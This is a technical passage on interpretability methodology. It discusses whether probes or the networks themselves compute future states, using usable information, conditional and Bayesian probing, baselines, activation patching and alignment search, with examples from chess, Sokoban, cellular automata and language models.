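*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) argues that probing should not aim to estimate mutual information, and uses an encrypted document as an example. The encrypted and decrypted versions have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because a reader with unlimited computing power could break the encryption. But the decrypted version is more useful, because its reader doesn't have to break the encryption.

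They use an alternative from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, which restricts the reader to a stated family V of functions. These functions turn an observation x into probabilities for each label y. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average loss that the family can reach or approach:

H_V(Y | X) = inf E[−log₂ f[x](y)], over all f in V

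Usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in uncertainty that X gives to readers in this family:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest loss for readers who don't see X. The family V must allow a reader to ignore X, for example by setting weights to zero, so that seeing X never raises the lowest loss. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can create usable information, as decrypting a message does for a human reader.

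On the ring, let V be the logistic probes, which assign the value 1 the probability

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·s + b))

where s is the list of present cells. Without seeing s, the best prediction is 50%, which costs 1 bit. Can any choice of weights do better? The average logistic loss is a convex function of w and b, so any point where its slope is zero in every direction is a minimum. At w = 0 and b = 0, the slope with respect to the weight on cell i is proportional to

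E[(1/2 − y) sᵢ]

The future value y is the exclusive-or of two or more cells, so it is independent of any single cell, and this average is zero. The slope with respect to b is zero too, because y is 1 half the time. Guessing is therefore the best that any logistic probe can do:

I_V(present state → future cell) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits

Suppose the network has computed the future cell c and stored it alongside the others. A logistic probe can put a weight of 20 on c, with an offset of −10 and zero weight on everything else. Its loss is less than 0.0001 bits, and larger weights bring it as close to zero as we like, so the usable information has risen from 0 bits to 1.

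Mutual information does not capture this distinction. The result still depends on the family and on how the network stores its information. The table compares four networks, where a and b are the two present cells that determine c, and r is an unrelated present cell.

| What the activations hold | Mutual information about c | Usable by logistic probes | Usable by probes with two hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
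| Present cells | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Present cells and c | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Present cells and the product ab | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Present cells and c ⊕ r | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Logistic probes give the right answer for the first two networks. They wrongly indicate that the third has computed a future cell, and they miss the future cell that the fourth has computed but stored in a nonlinear form. Probes with two hidden units don't distinguish between the networks.

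Usable information, unlike mutual information, depends on which variable is being predicted from the other. Xu and colleagues note that some functions are easy to compute but very hard to reverse. Finzi and colleagues tested this with eight steps of rule 30, one of the cellular automata from the previous section, which mathematicians believe is hard to reverse. Transformers reached the theoretical limit when predicting the later state from the earlier one, but consistently fell short of it in reverse. So even if a network's past inputs are hard to recover, that doesn't prevent a probe from simulating the future, which may be easier.

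A researcher can estimate usable information from any ordinary probe by subtracting the probe's loss, in bits, from H_V(Y). For linear regression with a fixed error variance, Xu and colleagues show that the measure equals R², the share of the variance that the probe explains, times the total variance. They also prove a limit on the estimation error, which shrinks with more data and a simpler family. Shannon's mutual information, by contrast, is hard to estimate when the variables have many dimensions. Usable information is therefore a sounder way to interpret existing probe results, but it doesn't add a new experimental test of whether the network or the probe did the computing.

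### Measuring what a baseline lacks

Researchers often subtract a baseline's score from the score of the activations. Hewitt and colleagues show that this can be misleading if the two contain different parts of the answer. Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes. One probe receives the baseline B and the activation R, and the other receives B with zeros in place of the activation. The difference in their losses estimates

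I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

In an invented chess example, a reply can land on one of two squares, each equally likely overall. A simple rule picks the right square 90% of the time. The network uses a long search to determine whether the rule is wrong in a given position, and stores only the result, as a yes-or-no flag. V is a family of probes that can apply the rule and combine its answer with the flag, but can't do the search.

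A probe given only the flag learns nothing about which square is right. Given only the board, it learns the obvious reply, which is worth 0.53 bits, so subtracting this baseline gives the network a score of −0.53 bits. A probe given both the board and the flag can find the right square every time. Conditional probing therefore gives the network a score of 0.47 bits, which is exactly what its search contributed.

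Hewitt and colleagues tested the method on ELMo, using its context-free word vectors as the baseline and softmax-linear probes as the family. For parts of speech, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. So about half of the apparent decline between the layers came from information about the word itself becoming harder to extract. In RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, part-of-speech information missing from the word vectors also lasted into deeper layers than simple subtraction had suggested.

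A study of lookahead would use the present state as the baseline. On the ring, a copier then scores zero with any of the families in the table, because a second copy of the cells gives the probe nothing new. This improves on the ordinary score, which gives the copier a full bit when the probes have two hidden units. But with those probes, the network that has computed c also scores zero, since the probes can compute c from the baseline. A positive score means that the activations make the future easier to predict for the chosen family of probes. The third network in the table would have a positive score with logistic probes, because its product ab saves the probe one step.

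### Usable information after a limited amount of data

V-information assumes that the researcher has found the best function in the family, as if there were unlimited training data. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, ask what a reader can extract after seeing only a dataset d_N of N examples. The reader starts with prior beliefs about how activations and labels are related, and updates them using the data. Bayesian mutual information is the difference between two cross-entropies:

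I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N)

The predictions come from the reader's beliefs, but their average loss is calculated under the true distribution, so information can make the predictions worse. Suppose two fair coins are independent, but a reader believes they match two times out of three. Without seeing the first coin, the reader's average loss on the second is 1 bit. After seeing it, the average loss is 1.085 bits, so the Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits. More data would correct the reader's belief.

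For probing, Pimentel and Cotterell chose priors that make the measure zero before the reader sees any data. As the data grows without limit, the measure approaches the true mutual information if the reader's possible beliefs include the truth, and V-information if they don't. The interesting part is how the measure changes as the reader sees more data. Description length, in contrast, keeps growing as the researcher sends more labels.

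Linear and MLP probes, trained on datasets ranging from a single example to a whole corpus, served as approximations to Bayesian readers. With little data on English grammatical relations, the activations of three large language models gave negative information because the probes overfitted the long vectors. FastText's simpler vectors gave positive information from the same data, but the large models did better once there was enough data. In predicting parts of speech, random word vectors slowly approached fastText as the data grew. This is expected, since both identify the word and so have the same mutual information with the label.

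For lookahead, the learning curve can separate a planner from a copier only if the reader doesn't already know too much about the rule. A reader might know that the answer is the exclusive-or of two cells on the ring, but not which of the 190 possible pairs it uses. Each random labelled state rules out each wrong pair with probability one half, so after ten examples only 0.18 wrong pairs remain on average, and this reader gets nearly the full bit from the copier. A reader who considers only logistic rules never gets any information from the copier, however much data it sees. The two readers differ because they consider different families of rules, and no neutral prior avoids that choice.

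### Which readers should count?

Hewitt and colleagues treat the family V as a hypothesis about how a network stores a property. They say researchers should choose V for reasons outside the theory of usable information, and they deliberately don't recommend a particular family. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, propose taking the family from the network itself. To find out how much information a component could use, they build a probe with exactly the same design as that component and train its weights.

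Their example is the attention head, the part of a transformer that compares places in the input and decides which ones to draw information from. For places i and j with activations rᵢ and rⱼ, it computes the score

(Krᵢ)ᵀ(Qrⱼ)

where K and Q are learned matrices, and then turns the scores into weights with a softmax. The researchers trained new K and Q matrices so that the weights would give high probability to the correct grammatical tree of a sentence. They estimated that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The probe extracted 28.0 of these bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, each at its best layer. It extracted far less from an untrained network.

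Without retraining, none of BERT's own attention heads produced weights that closely resembled the trees, although several heads might represent the trees jointly. The principle thus gives an upper limit on what a component uses, because it measures what the component could extract with the right weights, and its actual weights may do something else.

The bilinear chess probe of Jenner and colleagues has the same form as these scores. Its matrix A corresponds to the product KᵀQ, and its softmax runs over the 64 squares. If A has no higher rank than a head allows, the probe's accuracy measures how well an attention head at the next layer could find the square of a later move. That is a good reason to prefer this probe to an arbitrary MLP, but its accuracy doesn't show that any head in Leela finds that square.

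For planning in general, the next component may be the wrong model for a probe, because a plan can pass through several layers before it affects the output. One layer might decode a nonlinear code such as c ⊕ r, and a later layer might compare the result with other moves. A probe modelled on a single attention head could therefore miss a plan the network uses. A probe modelled on a full MLP layer, which often has thousands of hidden units, could easily compute the ring's future from the raw cells. Its success would show that the next layer could compute the future, but wouldn't tell us whether earlier layers already had.

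Using all the later layers as the reader would be worse. The family at each layer would then contain everything the remaining layers could compute with any weights, so it would be largest at the input. A reader at the input could extract anything that a reader after layer 10 could, by first computing what the network's first ten layers compute. The data-processing inequality would apply again, and usable information could never rise from one layer to the next. To see a network's computation as a rise in usable information, we have to keep the reader weak and use the same family at every layer.

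Another option is to keep the network's later layers with their actual weights. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) analyses model stitching, which trains a small map from one set of activations to another and then runs the frozen layers that follow. It proves that any increase in loss equals the information that the second set of activations adds to the first, for predictors that must use those layers. If a linear map could replace layers 6 to 10 of a chess network without increasing the loss, those layers would contribute nothing to its choice of move that a linear map couldn't. If the loss rose sharply, the layers would be doing some nonlinear computation that matters for the move, but this could as easily be evaluating the present position as looking ahead. Predicting a later move would require a new output, and the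 frozen layers might then compute that move themselves, as they can in V-probing.

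## Which comparisons show that the network did the work?

Some philosophers of mind have argued that a waterfall can play chess. The laws of physics take each starting state of the water to a different final state. We can label the starting states as chess positions and the final states as moves, choosing the labels so that each position leads to a good move. The waterfall is then a chess program under those labels, and we could make it a program that factors numbers by choosing different ones.

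One reply, from complexity theory, is to consider how a player would use the waterfall. The player would have to translate the chess position into a state of the water, wait, and translate the final state back into a move. But for the translation to give good moves, it would have to find those moves itself. The conjecture is that any chess program that uses a waterfall could play equally well without it, in about the same time and memory.

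The same principle applies to probes, which translate activations into future moves. A network has contributed to a prediction only if the prediction is cheaper to make with its activations than without them. Let c(X) be the size of the smallest probe that predicts the future from X to a given accuracy. The network's contribution is then

c(input) − c(activations)

If we count one hidden unit for each cell the probe has to combine, a probe on the raw input needs 8 units to predict the ring seven steps ahead. A probe on the network that copies its input also needs 8, so that network contributes 8 − 8 = 0 units. When the network has also computed one step, the probe needs only 4, so the network contributes 8 − 4 = 4 units.

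Nobody knows the smallest possible probe for a real network, so researchers compare trained probes. They train the same kind of probe on the network's activations and on substitute inputs produced without lookahead.

### The raw input

Bush and colleagues trained the same kinds of linear probe on the raw Sokoban board as on the agent's activations, to check whether the probes were learning to predict the agent's behaviour by themselves. The probes on the activations did far better, so a weighted sum of the raw numbers for a square is not enough to predict what will happen there.

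Even with the same kind of probe, the comparison is not equal. The board has only 7 numbers per square, so a one-square probe has 35 weights when applied to the board and 160 when applied to the activations. The board's numbers also describe only that square, while the activations can include information the agent has brought in from elsewhere. When Bush and colleagues gave the probes a three-by-three patch of squares, the baseline improved significantly and the probes on the activations barely improved. They conclude that the agent stores its plan for each square at that square. The result also suggests that the one-square baseline did badly partly because it covered so little of the board. A baseline that covers the whole board would better test whether the agent computes the future or only collects the facts a probe needs to compute it.

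A fair baseline also needs every other input the network received. Many chess networks receive earlier positions along with the current one. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trained a transformer to predict human players' moves, and the model's accuracy rose substantially when its input included the seven previous positions. A baseline that received only the current board would lack the information those positions contain about a player's intentions.

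A baseline can also fail because its probe is too weak. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, probed SynFlowNet, a network that designs molecules by chaining known chemical reactions. They trained linear probes to predict eleven properties of a molecule, first from the network's activations and then from chemical descriptors that standard software computes without the network. For drug-likeness, the probe on the descriptors explained 61% of the variance and the probe on the activations explained 59%. Drug-likeness is calculated from the molecule by a fixed formula, so it can be predicted perfectly without the network, but a linear probe can't do this because the formula is nonlinear.

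So it helps to train a larger baseline probe too. Suppose a linear probe scores 90% on a chess network's activations and 50% on the raw board, but a probe with 1,000 hidden units also reaches 90% on the raw board. The network has done some computation that the linear probe can't, but no more than 1,000 hidden units can do. It may still have looked ahead, because a future that a probe can easily compute is easy for the network too. If the larger baseline also fails, there is stronger evidence that the network computed the future, provided the baseline was trained well.

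The result also depends on the test data. When A S and colleagues tested only on molecules whose core structures did not occur in training, the activations' score stayed at 59%, but the descriptors' score, which had been higher, fell to 57%.

### An untrained copy of the network

Probing an untrained network shows how much of a probe's score comes from the network's design and input format rather than its training. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* describes this effect in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. Before training, the network's random layers already made the digits easier for a linear probe to classify, and the first ReLU helped most.

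In SynFlowNet, probes scored almost as well on an untrained copy of the network as on the trained one. For drug-likeness, the scores were 58.1% and 58.6%, and training added no more than 3.6 points on any of the eleven properties. Yet the trained network designs good molecules and the untrained one cannot. A S and colleagues conclude that probes of this kind can't detect what the training did. They used only one random copy, but a half-point gap is unlikely to become important with another.

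If the target is the network's own later moves, a random copy would play different moves, so the fair comparison uses the trained network's moves as labels for both sets of activations. Bush and colleagues instead trained new probes at each stage of their agent's training to predict what the agent at that stage would go on to do. The scores rose mostly early in training, but both the activations and the labels were changing, so part of the rise may have come from the agent's behaviour becoming easier to predict.

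If a probe is more accurate on the trained network than on an untrained copy, training made the target easier to extract, but this doesn't show that the network computed anything about the future. Probes were much more accurate on the trained Othello network than on its untrained copy, and their target was the present board.

### Earlier layers

Researchers can also apply the same probe to successive layers of the trained network. Later layers can't add information, so a probe that reads the whole layer can do better on a later one only if the layers in between have made the information easier to use. An advantage of this comparison is that both layers have had the same training.

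If a probe reads only one place, a rise in its accuracy from layer to layer may only mean that information has moved there. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured this movement in BT4, a version of Leela, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They broke its layers down into thousands of features, of which only a few are active on any one square, and measured how much each active feature affected the probability of a move. Across 1,000 positions, the effect became more concentrated through the layers on the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. By layer 14, almost all of it came from those two squares. A probe on the landing square could therefore improve even if the later layers computed nothing new about the game.

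A lack of improvement across layers is also ambiguous. Bush and colleagues' Sokoban probes did about equally well on all three of the agent's layers. But the agent runs its layers three times before each move, and the researchers probed it after the third run. By then even the first layer's activations could reflect planning, so they can't stand in for the unprocessed input.

A probe may also score lower on a later layer because that layer has dropped facts that were easy to read from the earlier one. Conditional probing can correct for this.

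### The chosen move and the possible answers

Part of the future can often be predicted from the network's present choice. In the chess puzzle with the rook on d4, White's knight moves to g6 and a pawn captures it there. A probe that detects only the knight's move can predict that the reply will land on g6, because captures are common replies to sacrifices, even if the activations contain nothing about the pawn. To measure this effect, a researcher can train one probe on the chosen move alone and another on the chosen move and the raw board. The second is usually the better baseline, since a network that selects a move by a heuristic has access to both.

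The list of possible answers can also reveal the future. If a probe has to pick a rook's destination from six squares and the rook can reach only one of them, the probe can find the answer without the network's activations. The accuracy of a probe given only the candidates measures how much they reveal by themselves.

An even simpler baseline uses only how often each answer occurs. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) compares such a baseline with linear probes that predict which tokens (words or parts of words) three language models will write later. On general text, the probes became less accurate the further ahead they predicted. At eight tokens ahead, they were no longer clearly better than the baseline at any layer of any of the three models. The researchers used this result as a negative control. If probes succeeded at such distances on another kind of text, such as rhyming verse, their success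 would not be due to a general property of the activations.

### A better description of the present

None of these comparisons can rule out that the trained network represents only the present position, but in a form that lets a probe predict the future with little computation.

Consider whether the rook on d4 can reach h4. The three squares between them have to be empty. If R is 1 when the rook is on d4, and e, f and g are 1 when the squares e4, f4 and g4 are empty, one ReLU unit gives the answer:

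ReLU(R + e + f + g − 3)

Whether the rook can reach a square is a fact about the present board. If a network stores this fact for every square, a linear probe can use the resulting map to predict where the rook will go. A linear probe on the raw board can't build the whole map, because an obstacle on the fourth rank matters only if the rook is moving along that rank. An untrained network is unlikely to contain such a clean map, and an early layer may not contain it yet. A probe on the trained network could therefore outperform all of these baselines even if the network never represents a later move.

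Chess networks do compute such maps. Lin and colleagues found a feature in Leela that marks the squares the player's own bishop can reach. When the feature was active on a square, the bishop could reach that square 98.7% of the time, and the feature was active on 85.8% of the squares the bishop could reach. For a feature that marks squares the player's knight can reach, the corresponding figures were 100% and 61.3%. For a third, which marks squares along a rank that an enemy rook covers, they were 99.3% and 23.8%.

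Leela also uses these maps to choose its move. In one position, White can checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, which a bishop on d3 protects. Leela gave this move a probability of 28.75%. Lin and colleagues cut the connections through which three features carried information from d3 to h7, and the probability fell to 23.35%. Reversing the features' contributions instead of removing them lowered it to 0.7%. They also copied the feature for the enemy rook's cover onto h7, as if the rook defended that square, and the probability fell to 9.32%.

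Such maps are useful to a network even if it never looks ahead. Monroe and colleagues designed their transformer to score a move by comparing the activations of its starting and ending squares. Training therefore favors activations that encode where each piece can move now. In one of their examples, a rook stands on c1, and part of the attention from that square goes to squares a rook's move away.

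Leela may still look ahead. Lin and colleagues report that in another of their positions, Leela shows the same lookahead that Jenner and colleagues found. But a probe for later moves can use both the maps and the lookahead, and its score doesn't separate the two.

On the ring, a description of the present and a forecast can even be the same number. Suppose a network learns to detect where a pattern changes, and stores for each cell whether its two neighbours differ. This describes the present, but it is also the cell's value one step later. A linear probe predicts the next state perfectly from this network but does no better than chance from the raw cells. No comparison of probe scores can show whether the stored number is a description or a forecast.

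Researchers can narrow the gap with stronger baselines. In chess, they could give the baseline probe maps of attacked squares and a list of legal moves along with the board, much as A S and colleagues gave theirs chemical descriptors. They could also replace the untrained copy with a network of the same design trained only to list legal moves. These baselines cover only the descriptions the researcher has thought of. Researchers can also change the rule that determines the future from the present. On the ring, changing the rule should change a forecast but not a record of which neighbours differ.

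### A test with the rejected path

Sion built a test in which the prompt states the rules. Each prompt describes a small graph with two first actions, A and B. Each action leads along its own branch, through a series of labelled states, to rewards at the end. A language model has to name the better action, and the test measures whether its activations also represent the branch it rejects.

The model had to be good at the task, because there is no clear reason to expect a model that guesses to represent either branch. Three models scored between 55% and 61% on two-step graphs, which was too close to guessing. In a separate check, Google's Gemma-4-31B got all 60 two-step graphs and 48 of 60 four-step graphs right.

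Sion probed for the second state on the rejected branch of a four-step graph. The original target was the branch's last state, but in 300 trial graphs that state always had the lowest reward in the prompt, so a decoder could have found it by comparing numbers. The probe used a bilinear score of rank 8 to compare the activation just before the model's answer with a fixed vector for each of six labels. Sion tested it on 293 pairs of graphs with the same best action but different rejected branches. A pair counted as correct only if the probe was right about both graphs, which would happen by chance in 1 of 36 pairs (0.028).

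| What the decoder used | Share of pairs correct |
|---|---|
| Activation just before the answer | 0.020 |
| Average of the prompt's input vectors | 0.000 |
| The same activation, after training on shuffled answers | 0.020 |
| Probes for four other states, then elimination | about 0.020 |
| Seven features of the text and the model's choice of A or B | 0.195 |

Before the test, Sion required the probe to beat all four baselines. It beat only one, the averaged input vectors. The decoder with the text features did almost ten times as well as the probe, even though it traced no paths. A probe that scored 0.15 would have been five times better than chance and still worse than this baseline. On the development data, a decoder given only the candidate labels got none of the pairs right, so the labels alone did not cause the leak.

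The failure was weak evidence about Gemma, because the probe could not find even states that the prompt named explicitly. Sion traced the problem to the label vectors, which were the same in every prompt. Replacing them with the activations at places where the labels occur in the prompt raised the probe's score to 68.8% of the pairs.

The probe might have succeeded by using only information about the path that the model did take. Each graph had only two states at the second step, one on each branch. A decoder that first identified the state on the chosen branch and then selected the other one got 81.8% of the pairs right.

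The same experiments also show how much a baseline's design matters. Sion trained two controls without the activation before the answer. A bilinear control with the same number of parameters as the probe scored 0.403, and a linear control scored 0.571. The activation therefore seemed to add about 0.29 over the bilinear control but only about 0.12 over the linear one.

### Matched worlds

Sion then redesigned the graphs so that elimination could not work. The rejected branch now splits into two paths of equal length, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. Each graph has a partner in which the two paths swap roles. The probe has to identify which of two states, X or Y, lies on the path to the reward. The answer is X in one graph and Y in its partner, while the model's choice, the text about the chosen branch and the set of labels stay the same.

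In Sion's late condition, the labels' vectors come from places in the prompt before the first changed word. Gemma processes text from left to right, so these vectors can't depend on the change. Sion checked 1,000 pairs and found the vectors identical to the last bit.

Any decoder that sees only the unchanged inputs can be right at most half the time. Let v stand for everything it sees: the model's choice, the two candidates and their vectors. Suppose that, given v, it answers X with probability p and Y with probability q. Both graphs produce the same v, so p and q are the same in both. The decoder is right with probability p in the first graph and q in the second, and its average accuracy is

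(p + q) / 2 ≤ 1/2

because p + q is at most 1. A decoder without randomness is the special case in which one of the two probabilities is 1. The result requires that any randomness be independent of which graph the decoder is looking at. If every pair counts equally, the ceiling is also 0.5 over the whole dataset.

This ceiling holds for decoders of any capacity. It does not apply to a decoder that also receives the activation before the answer, because Gemma has processed the changed rules by then. A high score from that decoder would rule out guessing from the choice and the labels, but a powerful enough probe could still recover the rules from the activation and trace the path itself.

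In chess, a researcher could pair positions in which the same first move is best but a rook later lands on different squares. A baseline that saw only the first move and the two candidate squares would have the same ceiling. But in Leela, information can pass between any two squares, so a change anywhere on the board could alter the activations on the candidate squares. Sion's stricter version, in which those activations stay the same, is possible only in a model that processes its input in order.

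Sion also had to correct the statistics. The original plan counted a pair as a success if both answers were right and took chance to be one in four, which assumes that the two answers are independent. If a probe with no information always gives opposite answers to the two graphs, it gets both right half the time and both wrong half the time. In a simulation of this case, the original test gave a false positive every time. Sion therefore switched to accuracy on single graphs, with 0.5 as chance, before recording any activations for the new design.

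In the first run, the probe scored 0.479 on the rejected branch. This result was inconclusive because the probe failed a positive control, a question that a working probe should be able to answer. It had to identify the first state on the chosen branch with an accuracy of 0.80, but reached only 0.399. With more data, and a layer selected using only this control, the probe passed with an accuracy of 0.886. It also identified the continuation of the chosen branch with an accuracy of 0.756.

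On the rejected branch in the late condition, the same method scored 0.521 (p = 0.18, so a probe with no information would do at least this well about 18% of the time). In the early condition, where the changed rules come before the labels' vectors, it scored 0.703. A decoder given only those vectors scored 0.445, and the best control scored 0.517, so the probe also needed the activation before the answer. Gemma may encode at each label whether the rules so far lead onwards or to a dead end. That would be a better description of the prompt, but not necessarily a path that Gemma traced when choosing.

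Sion concludes that this probe did not detect the rejected continuation in the late condition, but does not conclude that Gemma doesn't represent it. The result is exploratory. Sion did not run a confirming test because one with 600 groups of graphs would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect as small as the observed 0.02. The probe did better on the chosen branch than on the rejected one, but the two sets of graphs differ in several ways, so Sion treats the difference in performance as a hypothesis for later work.

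The experiments also don't show in which direction Gemma works through a graph, or whether it uses any of this information to choose. It could find the largest reward and trace the path back to A or B, and so choose correctly without following the rejected branch.

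## Do interventions on the network settle who did the computing?

Researchers can change a network's activations and see what happens to its output, rather than compare probe scores. A probe sits outside the network, so a future state that exists only in the probe can't affect the network's output. If a future state does affect the output, then presumably the network computed it. Whether this reasoning holds depends on how the researchers choose which part of the activations to change.

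### Swapping activations between inputs

In activation patching, researchers run the network on one input, the source, and save the activation at a chosen layer and position. They then run the network on a second input, the base, replace its activation at the same layer and position with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the base's output changes, the later layers use something at that position that differs between the two inputs.

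In the chess puzzle, a knight sacrifice opens the way for a rook to h4, but an extra black pawn on g4 would block the rook. Copying the h4 activation from the position with the extra pawn into the original puzzle might lower the probability of the sacrifice, as interventions on such squares do in Leela.

This procedure involves no training, and the network itself produced the swapped activation, so no outside model could have computed a future state. But the swap replaces everything at h4, so it doesn't show which fact mattered.

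### Removing what a probe has found

To test one particular fact, researchers can try to delete it and leave the rest of the activation alone. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with six linguistic properties in BERT. They trained a linear probe with weights W to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, and then projected each activation h onto the directions that the probe ignores:

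h ← Ph, where WP = 0

They trained a new probe on what was left, projected again, and continued until a probe scored within one point of always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the stripped activations to BERT's output layer and counted how often it still predicted the right word. Since any deletion can do damage, they also deleted the same number of random directions.

With its activations intact, BERT named 94% of the words correctly. (The words were visible in its input.)

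| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions deleted | Words right after deletion | Words right after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
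| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Deleting the part of speech did far more damage than deleting random directions. This comparison is weak for grammatical relations, because deleting them removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions. A probe could find phrase boundaries easily, yet deleting them did no harm, and even when BERT had to guess hidden words, the deletion lowered accuracy by only about one point. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in its earlier layers. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy had no clear relation to the damage from deletion.

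Networks can also encode a property that their training gave them no reason to use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe with 200 hidden units still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

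Much of this information came from word vectors already trained on other text. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on a network trained on the full, ordinary data fell from 82.5% to 61.4% (guessing gives 50%). In artificial data, networks encoded properties well above chance even when the researchers had distributed those properties at random.

A chess network could compute where the rook will land and then not use the result, or not use it after the layer that researchers test. So if deleting the future move has no effect, that doesn't show that the probe, rather than the network, computed it.

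A deletion that does have an effect is ambiguous too, because the deleted directions come from a trained probe. If a linear probe relies on the network's representation of where the pieces can move now, deleting the probe's directions would damage that representation, and the network would play worse even if it had never looked ahead.

Elazar and colleagues checked for such side effects by giving the true labels back to BERT's output layer and retraining that layer. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for the detailed parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so deleting the relations had also removed other information. This check would be hard to interpret for lookahead because a retrained layer could learn to use a future move that the original network never used.

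### Letting training find what to swap

Researchers can also swap a single variable between two inputs, if they can find where the network stores it. The usual method is distributed alignment search, which *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses to study how language models choose pronouns. It learns a rotation R of the activations, copies k of the rotated numbers from the source into the base, and rotates the result back:

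h′ = R⁻¹(k numbers from Rh_source, the rest from Rh_base)

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this as activation patching in a transformed coordinate system. Patching individual neurons is often the special case in which the transformation leaves the coordinates unchanged.

Training the rotation requires a hypothesis about which algorithm the network might be following. The algorithm computes the variable as one of its steps, so it predicts the output after each swap. With the network frozen, training adjusts R to make the network's outputs match these predictions. Interchange accuracy is the share of new swaps that produce the predicted output. Like a probe, the rotation is therefore trained on labels that the researcher supplies.

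A more flexible map than a rotation can compute the variable by itself. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, give an example with two bits that fits the ring. Suppose a network has to output a cell's value four steps ahead, c = a ⊕ b, where a and b are the present cells four places to either side. At an early layer, it has only copied a and b. Now take the map

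(a, b) → (a ⊕ b, b)

which loses no information, and which restores the original pair when applied twice. The table follows one swap of the first number.

| | Cells a, b | After the map |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Source | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Base with the source's first number | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The later layers receive the cells 0 and 0 and compute 0 ⊕ 0 = 0, which is the source's future value. They produce the source's future value for every pair of inputs, so the interchange accuracy is 100%. A researcher could conclude that the network had already stored the future cell at this layer, when only the map had computed it. Unlike a probe, an alignment map writes its result back into the network's activations, so a future state it computes can affect the network.

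Zaghw and colleagues point out that, in such a swap, setting the map's first number to 0 copies b into a rather than setting anything in the network to a fixed value. The intervention's effect therefore depends on the present state.

### Any algorithm can fit any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that the problem isn't limited to exclusive-or. The paper examines causal abstraction, the theory behind alignment search. In this theory, an algorithm is a graph of variables, and a network implements the algorithm if interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the graph. An alignment map is an invertible function, applied layer by layer, that determines which part of the network corresponds to which variable.

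The theorem puts no limit on how complicated the alignment map may be. It holds for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- It is possible to list all the inputs, as it is for texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The algorithm's variables fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
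- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, some alignment map makes the network implement the algorithm perfectly, at least for interventions that use values arising from real inputs.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. The network can produce at most countably many different activations, and there are uncountably many real numbers, so the map can give every activation a different value in every coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the entire input, which determines the value of any variable the algorithm computes.

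A swap mixes coordinates from different inputs, usually into a combination that no single input produces. Sutter and colleagues can therefore choose which activation the map's inverse assigns to that combination. They choose one that leads to the output the algorithm predicts, which the third condition guarantees exists. The map is then a lookup table for the algorithm's answers, much like the linear probe that memorised the future of every state on the ring. They call this a form of extreme overfitting.

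By this theorem, a chess network that chose every move by heuristics would also implement a ten-move search if the search picked the same moves.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that training can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained increasingly powerful maps. One task was to determine, given four vectors, whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. A small network did this with over 99% accuracy. The most natural algorithm checks each equality separately and then compares the results.

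With linear maps, interchange accuracy for this algorithm fell considerably at the third and last hidden layer, which might suggest that the two equalities were stored in the earlier layers. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer, so it no longer suggested where they were stored. The most complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks.

Training did not always find a good map. For an algorithm that carries the first vector along unchanged, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The nonlinear map could fit 1,000 training examples of this algorithm with over 99% accuracy, but it reached no more than 55% on 1,280,000. It probably lacked the capacity to represent the complicated function that the proof describes.

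The other main task used Pythia language models ranging from 31 to 410 million parameters. Each text introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and then has Kristi give something to somebody. The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's one internal variable records which person is giving.

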